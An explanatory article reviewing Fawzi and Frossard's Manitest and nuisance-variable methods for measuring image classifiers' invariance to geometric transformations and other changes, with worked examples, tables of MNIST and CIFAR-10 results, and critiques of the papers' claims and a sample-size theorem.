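# Fawzi and Frossard's early measurements of classifier invariance: Manitest and nuisance variables

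## What invariance means, and where the two papers stand in the lab's work

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "the digit 4". Developers usually train a classifier, which means that an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match the correct ones on a large set of example images. A good classifier should keep its label when someone shifts the picture by a few pixels, tilts it or dims the light, because the object in it is still the same. Invariance means giving the same label after a change that should not affect it.

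Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard, of the Signal Processing Laboratory LTS4 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), published two methods for measuring a classifier's invariance. *Manitest* (2015) searches for the smallest geometric transformation that changes the classifier's label. *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (2016) averages the classifier's confidence over random changes and draws samples of the changes that cause errors. Both papers grew out of the lab's wider effort to find out how little it takes to change a classifier's answer.

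### Invariance, nuisance and test accuracy

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) defines a network f as invariant to a transformation t if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. Trained classifiers rarely meet this strict definition, and for some transformations they shouldn't, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. In practice, people want to know how large a transformation can be before the classifier's label changes.

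A nuisance variable is a factor such as viewpoint, warping or occlusion (something covering part of the object) that alters an image but not its correct label. Some nuisances form a transformation group, a family of geometric changes that one can combine and undo. For example, two rotations combine into another rotation, and rotating the image back restores the original. Occlusion does not form such a group, because no reverse operation brings back the hidden pixels. Manitest works on transformation groups, while the 2016 method also covers nuisances like occlusion.

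Researchers usually judge a classifier by its test error, the share of wrong labels it gives to images kept out of training. Test error is a poor guide to invariance because, as Fawzi and Frossard point out in the nuisance paper, a test set usually holds a restricted range of images from the same distribution as the training set. If every training digit is upright and centered, every test digit is too, and the error rate doesn't measure how well the classifier handles tilted digits.

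A more accurate classifier can even be less robust. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured how much they had to distort the pixels of handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, before a model got every training image wrong. A linear classifier with an extreme penalty on large weights mislabelled 20% of test digits, and fooling it took an average distortion of 0.14. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units mislabelled only 1.64%, but an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to fool it. These distortions changed pixel values rather than shifting or rotating the images.

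The experiments in the two EPFL papers use a few standard classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training examples. This boundary is flat in a linear SVM and can curve in one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes the image through layers of small learned filters and pools neighbouring responses, so that the exact position of a feature matters less. A scattering transform also filters and pools in layers, but its filters are fixed wavelets, chosen so that small deformations of the image change its output only slightly. A separate classifier then assigns a label based on the features it produces.

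MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and networks trained for its recognition challenge classify images into 1,000 classes.

### How researchers measured invariance before 2015

One approach examined single artificial neurons. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) set a threshold for each neuron so that it fired on about 1% of random inputs. They found inputs that strongly excited the neuron, transformed them by varying amounts, and measured how often it still fired. The neuron's score was this local firing rate divided by the 1% global rate, so a neuron that fired on every transformed version scored 100. A network's score was the mean over the best-scoring neurons in its deepest layer.

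Their inputs were sinusoidal gratings (striped patterns whose position and angle they could vary exactly) and natural videos, where the "transformed" image was the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. They argued that one cannot identify a feature's specific invariances from object recognition performance. By their measure, stacked autoencoders (networks trained layer by layer to reconstruct their input) became only modestly more invariant with depth, while convolutional deep belief networks became much more so.

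Fawzi and Frossard criticized earlier tests of this sort for handling only one-dimensional transformations such as rotation alone, only neural networks, or only simple images such as gratings, and for relying on heuristic quantities. The criticism about simple images is not quite fair to Goodfellow and colleagues, who added the videos because gratings allow so few kinds of change. The other criticisms are better founded. An SVM has no layers of neurons whose firing one could count, and Quiroga and colleagues, reviewing the firing-rate measure years later, found no justification for the 1% threshold and no method for choosing how many of the best neurons to average.

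Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, studied whole layers of features. They examined how transforming an image changes its features, with invariance as the special case of no change, and identified the layers of a CNN where certain geometric invariances appear. Quiroga and colleagues describe the method as fitting an affine map from the features of the original image to those of the transformed one, then measuring how far the map is from the identity. The test requires access to the features and a separate fit for each layer. It also doesn't measure whether the label changes, since features can shift considerably without changing the label, while a slight shift near a decision boundary can change it.

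The remaining option was to build a dataset of transformed images and measure accuracy on it. A well-known example is NORB, which LeCun, Huang and Bottou introduced in 2004 and which shows objects under varying pose and lighting. This method works for any classifier and tests its decisions directly. Fawzi and Frossard objected to the labour of carefully designing a new dataset before anyone can compare classifiers on common ground. The result also depends on which transformations the designers include and how large they are.

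### The smallest change that alters the label

The alternative is to search, for each image, for the point at which the label changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, wrote this down in a form general enough to cover most of the lab's earlier work. Let f be the classifier and 𝓡 the set of changes under study, and let T_r(x) be the image x after change r. The smallest change that alters the label is

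$$r^*(x) = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \|r\|_{\mathcal{R}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(T_r(x)) \neq f(x),$$

where ‖r‖ with the subscript 𝓡 is whatever measure of size suits that kind of change. The robustness of the classifier is the average size over images x drawn from the data distribution μ:

$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\, \|r^*(x)\|_{\mathcal{R}}.$$

Larger values mean a more robust classifier. Defining a concrete measure requires choosing which changes count and how to measure their size.

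*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) allows any pattern of numbers r to be added to the pixel values, so T_r(x) = x + r, and measures the size of r by its Euclidean length divided by that of the image. The smallest r that changes the label is called an adversarial perturbation. For a linear classifier f(x) = wᵀx + b, where the sign gives the label, this perturbation is exactly r* = −f(x)w/‖w‖², because the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. For other classifiers, the DeepFool algorithm replaces f with a linear approximation at the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The algorithm is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, but it found smaller ones than the methods the paper compared it with.

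For GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, the average perturbation needed to change the classification was about 0.2% of the image's norm. On CIFAR-10, the average was 2.3% for a network with 11.5% test error and 3.0% for a less accurate one with 22.6% error.

Manitest applies the same formula to geometric transformations. The set 𝓡 is a transformation group, for instance all combinations of shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and T_r warps the image. The size of a transformation is the length of the shortest path from the original image to the warped one through other transformed versions of the image, again divided by the image's norm.

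The constraint in the formula compares the classifier's new label with its earlier one and does not include the correct label. A classifier that answers "4" to every input never changes its label, so it gets the highest possible robustness score. Scores of this kind are therefore meaningful only alongside the error rate.

### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, built a small example of a classifier that makes no mistakes but is still fragile. It tells vertical lines from horizontal ones in square images of d pixels. Line pixels start at 1 and background pixels at 0, and then a tiny amount a is added to every pixel of a vertical-line image and subtracted from every pixel of a horizontal-line image.

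A person would sort these images by the direction of the line. A linear classifier can do it by brightness alone:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,(\text{sum of all pixels}) - 1.$$

With 5 × 5 images and a = 0.01, a vertical-line image has a pixel sum of 5 + 25 × 0.01 = 5.25, which gives f = 0.05. A horizontal-line image has a sum of 4.75, which gives f = −0.05. The sign is right for all ten images, so the error is zero. But subtracting 0.01 from every pixel of a vertical-line image brings f down to 0, and any further darkening changes the label to "horizontal". The line has not moved, and no viewer would notice the change. In general, the smallest perturbation has length a√d, which is 0.05 here, compared with an image length of about 2.26. This length approaches zero as a does.

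Training a better linear classifier would not help. Without the brightness difference, the five vertical-line images add up to a uniformly white square, and so do the five horizontal ones. Any linear score then has the same total over both classes, so it cannot be positive on all of one and negative on all of the other. With the difference present, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the robustness of an error-free linear classifier, on two equally common classes, is at most half the distance between the classes' average images. Here that is a√d, so no error-free linear classifier is more robust than the brightness rule. An SVM would not help either, because even the widest available margin is this small. A classifier that can use products of pairs of pixels is not subject to this limit. On 2 × 2 images, one such classifier also made no errors, and the smallest change that altered its label visibly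 altered the direction of the line.

The authors conclude that, between classifiers of similar accuracy, the more robust one has learned a stronger concept of the task. The example also shows why the choice of changes matters. Rotating a vertical-line image by a quarter turn leaves its pixel sum the same, so the brightness rule still labels the image "vertical" even though the line is now horizontal. This classifier would look perfectly invariant if it were scored on quarter turns alone, but only because it ignores the line's orientation.

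A random perturbation of the 25 pixels brightens some and darkens others. Only about 1/√d of its length changes the overall brightness, so it has to be roughly √d times longer than the adversarial perturbation to flip the label. The 2017 review by Fawzi and colleagues reports the same √d relation for much more general classifiers. The MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues fit this pattern: random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors on the 100-unit network that failed completely at a tailored distortion of 0.058. Worst-case robustness (resistance to the most damaging small change) and average-case robustness (resistance to changes drawn at random) therefore need separate measurements. Manitest measures the worst case, while the score in the nuisance paper is an average.

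### The order of events

The smallest-change definition predates the lab's papers on it. In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues defined, for an image x and a chosen wrong label, the shortest r for which the classifier gives x + r that label, with all pixel values kept in their normal range. The theory paper with the line example followed in February 2015, and its first version defines robustness in nearly the later form, allowing any change of label and averaging over images. Fawzi and colleagues note one difference from Szegedy and colleagues, who asked for the smallest change that makes the label wrong. On that reading, an image the classifier already mislabels needs no change, so the lab's version gives somewhat larger values.

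*Manitest* came out in July 2015, and Fawzi and Frossard presented it at the British Machine Vision Conference in Swansea that September. They relate the definition to the adversarial noise of Szegedy and colleagues rather than presenting it as new. They say their own step was to replace generic perturbations with geometric transformations and take the metric from the group. They do not cite the lab's own theory paper.

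DeepFool appeared in November 2015, after Manitest, so Manitest does not build on it. In DeepFool's review of related work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe Manitest in one sentence, as a study of "finding the minimal geometric transformation that fools image classifiers" that also provided a quantitative measure of robustness.

The nuisance paper, of September 2016, cites DeepFool, but its wording can mislead about the order in which the work appeared. Fawzi and Frossard list the work of Szegedy and colleagues, the theory paper and DeepFool together as studies of minimal additive perturbations, then write that this worst-case definition was "later" applied to geometric transformations in Manitest. Manitest came later than the first two, but not later than DeepFool.

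Fawzi wrote his doctoral thesis, *Robust image classification* (Fawzi, 2016), under Frossard's supervision and defended it on 16 December 2016. The thesis is arranged by type of perturbation, not by date. It begins with adversarial perturbations, first an algorithm for estimating them and then the theory of their limits. It then covers "semi-random" noise, where an adversary can choose the worst change only within a randomly chosen set of directions. It ends with geometric deformations and structured nuisances such as occlusion, along with the methods for measuring invariance and for sampling a classifier's "weak spots".

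## Manitest (2015): the smallest transformation that changes the label

Manitest scores a classifier by the lab's smallest-change formula, applied to a transformation group. Fawzi and Frossard write I for the image, I_τ for the image after a transformation τ, and e for the identity, the transformation that moves nothing. The score for one image is

$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\|I\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I_\tau) \neq f(I),$$

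where d(e, τ) is the size of the transformation and ‖I‖ is the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A classifier's invariance score is the average of Δ over many images, and higher is better. Fawzi and Frossard averaged over a random subset of the training images, so their scores describe how a classifier handles transformed versions of pictures it has already learned from.

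### Why parameters and pixel distance both fail

The hard part is choosing d, because shifts are measured in pixels, rotations in degrees and changes of scale as ratios. Combining these parameters into a single size requires weights, and no one set of weights suits every image. For example, a quarter turn leaves a picture of a plain round plate unchanged but lays a "1" on its side.

Another option is to measure the norm of the difference between the two images, ‖I_τ − I‖. This pixel distance depends on the image and puts shifts and rotations on one scale, but it stops growing once the transformed object no longer overlaps the original. Fawzi and Frossard illustrate this with an object and two transformed copies, one shifted slightly and the other moved and rotated a long way. Neither copy overlaps the original, so both are at the same pixel distance from it. A classifier that still recognises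 the distant copy is more robust than one that recognises only the near copy, but a score based on pixel distance would not reflect this difference. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk, 2011) makes the same point with a black disk on a white background, where the pixel distance stays constant once the disk has moved by more than its diameter.

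### The shortest path through transformed images

Pixel distance is still a sensible measure of very small changes, and Manitest uses it only for those. All the transformed versions of one image form a curved surface in the space of all images, the image appearance manifold. It has as many dimensions as the group has parameters, so two for shifts and four for combinations of shift, rotation and scale. A path γ on this surface starts at the original image and passes through intermediate versions to the transformed one. Its length is the sum of the small pixel distances along the way:

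$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \right\| dt.$$

The geodesic distance d(e, τ) is the length of the shortest such path.

To compute it, one needs to know how fast the image changes with each parameter. Fawzi and Frossard use a matrix G_τ whose entry for parameters i and j is the inner product of ∂I_τ/∂θ_i and ∂I_τ/∂θ_j, the derivatives of the image with respect to those parameters. For rotation alone, G_τ has a single entry, ‖∂I_θ/∂θ‖². For rotation and scale together, it is a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entry measures how much the two changes affect the same pixels in the same way. A small parameter step v then has length √(vᵀG_τv). A rule that gives every small step a length, which may depend on where the step begins, is called a Riemannian metric. This one makes steps in different parameters comparable, and it does so separately for each image.

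### A worked example

A case simple enough to solve by hand, and not taken from the paper, is a Gaussian blob: a round bright spot on an endless dark background, with brightness exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²). Its squared norm is πs². When the blob moves sideways, the squared norm of its derivative is π/2 wherever it happens to be. Every pixel of movement therefore adds the same length, the shortest path is a straight line, and a shift of t pixels has the normalised geodesic distance

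$$\frac{t\sqrt{\pi/2}}{s\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{2}\,s}.$$

The normalised pixel distance between the two blobs is √(2(1 − exp(−t²/4s²))). For a blob of width s = 2 pixels, the two measures compare as follows.

| Shift | Geodesic distance | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 8 pixels | 2.83 | 1.40 |
| 16 pixels | 5.66 | 1.41 |

The geodesic distance doubles when the shift doubles, while the pixel distance barely changes for shifts beyond 8 pixels. Rotations can be measured on the same scale. If the blob sits 8 pixels from the centre of the image, rotating the image by half a radian (about 29 degrees) moves the blob along a 4-pixel arc, so the path has length 1.41, the same as for a 4-pixel shift. For this blob, a Manitest score of 1.7 corresponds to a shift of about 4.8 pixels.

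Because the width s is in the denominator, halving a blob's width doubles its distance from its shifted copy. The effect is worse for perfectly sharp edges, where Nagaraj and colleagues point out that the pixel distance grows as the square root of a small shift. Cutting a path into n equal steps then gives a total proportional to n × √(1/n) = √n, which grows without bound as the steps shrink. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) likewise finds that the geodesic distance for a shape with smoothed edges grows without bound as the smoothing shrinks, and gets a finite value by dividing by a reference distance on the same surface. Manitest divides by the image's norm, which does not remove the effect. Scores for two classifiers on the same images are comparable because both use the same distances, but scores from two datasets depend partly on how sharp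 the images are.

### Searching outward from the original image

For real images, the shortest path can't be written as a formula, so Manitest computes distances numerically with Fast Marching, an algorithm that spreads a front outward from a starting point and records the distance at which it reaches each location. The algorithm runs on a regular grid of parameters, where each node represents one transformation. Fawzi and Frossard spaced the nodes 0.5 pixels apart for shifts, π/20 radians (9 degrees) for rotations and 0.1 for scale.

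1. The identity gets distance 0 and every other node gets infinity. All nodes start as "unknown".
2. The algorithm picks the unknown node with the smallest distance and marks it "known", which freezes its value.
3. It warps the image by that node's transformation and runs the classifier. If the label has changed, the search ends, and the node's distance divided by ‖I‖ is the score for the image.
4. Otherwise it updates the node's unknown neighbours. Each keeps the smallest of its old distance, the distance by a direct step from the newly frozen node, and the distance by the best route that crosses the line between that node and another known neighbour.
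5. It returns to step 2.

Since nodes freeze in order of increasing distance, the first label change found is the nearest one on the grid. The route across the line in step 4 distinguishes Fast Marching from Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths in networks. Dijkstra's algorithm only allows paths along the links between nodes, so on a square grid with links in four directions it would overestimate a diagonal distance by 41%, however fine the grid. Fast Marching estimates the distance at points between nodes by linear interpolation and finds the best crossing point by solving a quadratic equation.

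The program creates nodes only as the front reaches them, so it does no computation for transformations beyond the first one that changes the label. Fawzi and Frossard capped the search at 50,000 iterations, but for every image they tried, it found a transformation that changed the label before reaching the cap.

### What limits the search

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At 20 grid values per parameter, a full grid has 400 nodes for two parameters, 160,000 for four and 64 million for the six of a general affine map, which adds shearing and unequal stretching. Fawzi and Frossard considered this acceptable because they were interested in groups with at most six parameters, though their experiments stopped at four. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, acknowledge that Manitest finds the minimum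 within its grid, but they designed ManiFool to avoid this computation.

A coarse grid can also make a classifier look more invariant than it is. With 9-degree steps, the search misses a failure at 5 degrees if the classifier recovers by 9.

A subtler difficulty is that the computed distances may be inaccurate if the metric is anisotropic, meaning that a small parameter step has different lengths in different directions. The metric is isotropic for shifts of the round blob, but not for a Gaussian stroke four times as long as it is wide, which changes four times as fast when it moves sideways as when it moves lengthwise. Mirebeau (2012), in *Anisotropic Fast-Marching on cartesian grids using Lattice Basis Reduction*, explains that the original Fast Marching algorithm converges to the true distances as the grid gets finer if the metric is isotropic or its unequal directions line up with the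 grid. This condition covers an upright stroke but not a slanted one. A variant that uses eight neighbours also works for slanted directions up to a ratio of about 2.4.

Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that their metrics are too anisotropic to guarantee convergence. They report that the anisotropy is usually modest near the identity and that the estimates are accurate in practice when the grid is fine, but they give no figures. They add that existing remedies would be easy to apply. Mirebeau's algorithm handles any degree of anisotropy, but it works only in two or three dimensions, so it does not apply to their four-parameter group. The errors probably have little effect on comparisons between classifiers, because the distances depend only on the image and are the same for every classifier.

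### Four classifiers on handwritten digits

On MNIST, Fawzi and Frossard compared a linear SVM, an SVM with an RBF kernel, a CNN and a scattering transform. The CNN had two layers, each with 5 × 5 filters followed by max pooling, which keeps the largest response in each 2 × 2 window. The scattering features went to a classifier based on principal component analysis (PCA), which models the main directions in which each class varies. The "similarity" group combines shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

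| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | CNN | Scattering + PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, scale and rotation | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, similarity | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The scores for the similarity group are necessarily the lowest in every column because that group contains the other two. The search therefore has more transformations that change the label and more paths to reach them.

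Fawzi and Frossard conclude that two classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance. The evidence in the table is the result for shifts, where the scattering classifier scores 2.1 and a CNN with almost the same error scores 1.7. This gap fits the theory behind scattering transforms. The other two gaps between these classifiers are only 0.1, in opposite directions. Fawzi and Frossard chose the number of images to keep the confidence intervals small but do not report the intervals, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.1 is meaningful. Both classifiers are more accurate and more invariant than the SVMs.

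Fawzi and Frossard also give individual scores for one image of a "4" under scale and rotation. The linear SVM's label changed after a slight change of scale, at a score of 0.05. The RBF SVM's label changed at 1.2, the CNN's at 1.6 and the scattering classifier's at 2.2, where the digit was much larger or smaller and rotated as well. They then mapped all the rotations and scales at which each classifier still labeled the image "4". The map showed, as an average score could not, that the CNN and the scattering classifier kept this label under nearly any change of scale in the tested range but only under moderate rotations.

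### Training on transformed digits

Data augmentation, the common practice of adding transformed copies of the training images to the training set, was already known to improve accuracy. Fawzi and Frossard measured how it affects invariance. They trained both SVMs on MNIST with growing numbers of randomly transformed digits, which were shifted by up to 3 pixels in each direction, rotated by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and rescaled by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

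With augmentation, both SVMs became steadily more invariant. The RBF SVM's similarity score rose from 1.1 to roughly the scattering classifier's 1.6, passing the CNN's 1.5. Fawzi and Frossard found this surprising because an SVM has no built-in mechanism for ignoring position. However, the CNN was trained without augmentation, so the experiment does not show that an SVM can match a CNN trained on the same data. The augmentation also used the same group of transformations that the score tests, so it is unclear whether the SVM would resist other kinds of change.

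Adding transformed copies also enlarges the training set, and more data might help on its own. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the two effects by keeping both training sets at 50,000 images. The ordinary set held centred digits, and the augmented set held four shifted versions of each of 12,500 digits. Kauderer-Abrams then shifted test digits by up to 10 pixels and measured how far the network's outputs moved. Every network trained on shifted digits was more invariant than every network trained on centred ones. For example, a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on augmented data, was more invariant than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on ordinary data. The experiment used a different measure and tested only shifts, but it supports Fawzi and Frossard's claim about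 augmentation and extends it to CNNs.

### Deeper networks on photographs

Fawzi and Frossard trained CNNs with one, two and three layers on the CIFAR-10 photographs, adding each new layer on top of the previous ones. The test errors were 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%. The invariance score rose with each layer for all three groups. The third layer cut the error by only 2.3 percentage points but raised the score strongly. They take this as further evidence that accuracy and invariance are separate properties.

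They also looked at individual transformations that fooled the three-layer network, using only images it had classified correctly. For images with average or lower scores, the original and transformed versions were hard to tell apart by eye. For the highest-scoring images, the change was obvious, though a person would probably still have recognised the object.

Scores on CIFAR-10 were generally much lower than on MNIST, and Fawzi and Frossard suggest that invariance is harder to achieve on photographs. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the same shift can get a lower score on a photograph than on a thin white digit. Smooth areas of a photograph add to its norm but contribute little to the distance measured when it is shifted. The barely visible transformations that change the label are better evidence of fragility, because they do not depend on the scale of the score.

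The experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of pooling and the number of filters. Each added layer consisted of a convolution, a nonlinearity and a pooling step over 3 × 3 windows that roughly halved the resolution, so the three-layer network had three rounds of pooling, as well as more filters. Fawzi and Frossard credit pooling for the good MNIST scores of the CNN and the scattering classifier. The results of Goodfellow and colleagues also gave some reason to suspect pooling here, because the deep belief networks that gained most from depth had pooling and the stacked autoencoders did not. In the autoencoders, depth mattered less than the choice of regularisation (penalties that keep a network simple).

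Later experiments complicate the suspicion. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) trained networks with and without pooling on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured how much random smooth warps changed their internal features. Before training, the networks with pooling were more stable. After training, the two kinds were nearly equally stable at every layer, and those with pooling were less stable than before. In both kinds, stability changed largely because the learned filters became smoother or rougher. In Kauderer-Abrams's experiment, the number of layers of either type made no consistent difference without augmentation. With augmentation, the deeper networks were more invariant than the shallower ones but did not differ among themselves. Kauderer-Abrams attributes this to depth rather than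 to the type of layer.

So pooling may not explain the rise on CIFAR-10. But neither study measured the smallest transformation that changes the label, and features can be stable under random warps even when a well-chosen warp changes the label. Running Manitest on networks of equal depth with and without pooling would test this explanation directly.

### When a high score is a bad sign

On a classifier that gives every image the same label, Manitest would run to its 50,000-iteration cap without finding a transformation that changes the label. Goodfellow and colleagues' score divides by the global firing rate, so an always-active neuron doesn't count as invariant. Manitest has no such correction, so its score should be reported with the classifier's error rate. The problem also arises outside contrived cases. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues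 (2022) found that untrained networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones.

An accurate classifier can also be too invariant. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that they could run backwards, from its final values to an image. They combined the final values that determine the label for one picture with the remaining final values for another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The network was about as accurate as standard networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

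Manitest also doesn't account for rotations large enough to change the correct label. A classifier that still outputs "6" after the digit has been rotated into a 9 scores higher than one that switches to "9".

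## The nuisance paper (2016): average robustness and samples of the failures

Manitest does not measure whether the failures it finds are common, and its grid search becomes impractical with more than a few parameters. In the nuisance paper, Fawzi and Frossard addressed both limits with an average score and a method for sampling failures. The score and the sampling method apply to any nuisance that a list of numbers can describe.

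### The nuisance score

The score uses the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the classes, which a neural network computes in its last layer. Let ℓ(x) be the correct label of image x, and let T_θ(x) be the image after a nuisance θ, such as a particular warp or a particular set of covered pixels. The user chooses a prior p_T(θ|x), a probability distribution that describes which nuisances are likely. The score for one image is the average confidence in the correct label,

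$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_T(\cdot|x)}\left[\,p(\ell(x) \mid T_\theta(x))\,\right],$$

and the nuisance score is the average of μ(x) over images. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The score depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 after small shifts and 0.2 after large ones. If the prior makes 90% of shifts small, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. If only half the shifts are small, the score is 0.575.

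The formula includes the correct label, so unlike Manitest, it does not reward a classifier for answering "4" to every input. Such a classifier has a nuisance score of only 0.1 on ten equally common digits.

The score averages the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so it can differ from accuracy. A classifier that always gives the correct digit a probability of 0.6 makes no errors, but it gets the same score, 0.6, as one that is always certain and is right 60% of the time. For classifiers that return only a label, Fawzi and Frossard set the confidence to 1 when the label is correct and 0 otherwise, so the score is the accuracy on altered images.

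Researchers still use averages of this kind. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to produce versions of a patient's image with a different age or sex, then averages a classifier's predictions over a chosen distribution of those variables. It also measures worst-case sensitivity, since an average can hide a bad result for one group.

### How many images the estimate needs

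Nobody can compute the average over all possible images and nuisances exactly, so Fawzi and Frossard use a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the full average with an average over random draws. They draw M images, draw N nuisances for each, and average the NM confidences. Their Theorem 1 gives two conditions for this estimate to fall within t of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ. In general, the number of images must satisfy

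$$M \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

If the prior is the same for every image, the theorem requires only that the product NM reach this value. On that basis, Fawzi and Frossard write that N and M "in the order of 100" give very accurate estimates. Their one-page summary of the paper states only the condition on NM.

The condition on M is correct, but the condition on NM is not. Fawzi and Frossard's proof, in the supplement, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. If each image gets its own random nuisances, the M image averages are independent, and the inequality applies with n = M. For the second condition, the proof treats all NM confidences as independent, on the grounds that the images and nuisances are drawn independently of each other. But the N confidences from a single image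 are not independent, because they will all tend to be low if that image is hard to classify.

A simple counterexample, not taken from the paper, is a classifier that is always right on half of all images and always wrong on the other half, whatever the nuisance. Its true score is 0.5, but an estimate from a single image is either 0 or 1, however many nuisances one draws. Yet with M = 1 and N = 1,000, the second condition implies that the estimate is within about 0.04 of the true score 95% of the time.

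The variance of the estimate shows what extra nuisances can and cannot do:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\rho) = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu(x) \text{ between images}}{M} + \frac{\text{average variance within an image}}{NM}.$$

Drawing more nuisances per image reduces only the second term. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview every member of a few households, because people who live together often give similar answers.

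The correction matters most for the ImageNet experiment, which used 200 images with 100 warps each and the same prior for every image. At 95% confidence, the NM condition gives a margin of about ±0.01, but the valid condition guarantees only about ±0.10. The MNIST experiment used 1,000 images with 1,000 transformations each, which guarantees about ±0.04. Because the MNIST prior depends on the image, the theorem as published gives no tighter margin for that experiment.

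These are worst-case margins, and the actual errors are probably smaller. The normal approximation gives a margin of at most about ±0.07 for the ImageNet scores and ±0.02 for an MNIST score of 0.90. Comparisons between networks can be even more precise if every network is tested on the same images, because a hard image then lowers all the scores together. Fawzi and Frossard do not say whether they used the same images for every network, and they give no confidence intervals for the differences.

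Warping 20,000 images once each, instead of 200 images 100 times, would have given the ImageNet experiment the theorem's guaranteed margin of about ±0.01 with the same number of classifications.

### Handwritten digits under affine changes

On MNIST, Fawzi and Frossard tested random affine transformations, which have six parameters and can shift, rotate, rescale, stretch and shear the digit. The prior was a Gaussian centred on no change, with a spread based on Manitest's Riemannian metric, so it favoured transformations that barely alter the digit's appearance. A parameter α set the strength, and lowering it from 100 ("mild") to 10 ("severe") made typical transformations about 3.2 times as large.

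Fawzi and Frossard trained networks with one hidden layer (CNN-1) and two (CNN-2), each with three modifications. Dropout randomly switched off half the units in the last fully connected layer during training. Data augmentation applied a small random shift to 10% of the training samples. A spatial transformer, an extra module, predicted six affine parameters from the input and used them to warp the image before the rest of the network classified it, so it could learn to straighten a distorted digit.

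| | Plain | + dropout | + augmentation | + spatial transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1, test error | 1.26% | 0.88% | 1.04% | 0.93% |
| CNN-1, score (mild) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CNN-1, score (medium) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CNN-1, score (severe) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| CNN-2, test error | 1.16% | 0.68% | 1.09% | 0.79% |
| CNN-2, score (mild) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
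| CNN-2, score (medium) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CNN-2, score (severe) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Fawzi and Frossard write that augmentation lowered test accuracy while raising robustness. This fits the table only if they added augmentation to networks that already had dropout. In that case, augmentation raised the error from 0.88% to 1.04% for CNN-1 and from 0.68% to 1.09% for CNN-2. If they added it to the plain networks instead, it lowered the error slightly. The conclusion about robustness is the same either way, because dropout changed no robustness score by more than 0.01.

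The dropout result is the paper's best evidence that accuracy and robustness are different properties. Dropout removed 30% of CNN-1's errors and 41% of CNN-2's but had almost no effect on the nuisance score. Augmentation had the opposite pattern, and its benefit was largest for severe transformations, where CNN-1's score rose from 0.31 to 0.44. The augmentation used small shifts, with no rotation or shearing. The test transformations also included shifts, so the result does not show that training on shifts helps with other transformations.

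The second layer raised the plain network's score by 0.04 to 0.07, which Fawzi and Frossard connect with Manitest's finding that deeper networks were more invariant. But when both networks had a spatial transformer, a module for straightening digits, the shallower one scored within 0.01 of the deeper one at every strength.

The scores for severe distortions are harder to interpret because Fawzi and Frossard did not test how well people recognise the same distorted digits. If some of those digits are no longer legible, a perfect score would be impossible and the distortion would not count as a nuisance.

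### ImageNet under piecewise affine warps

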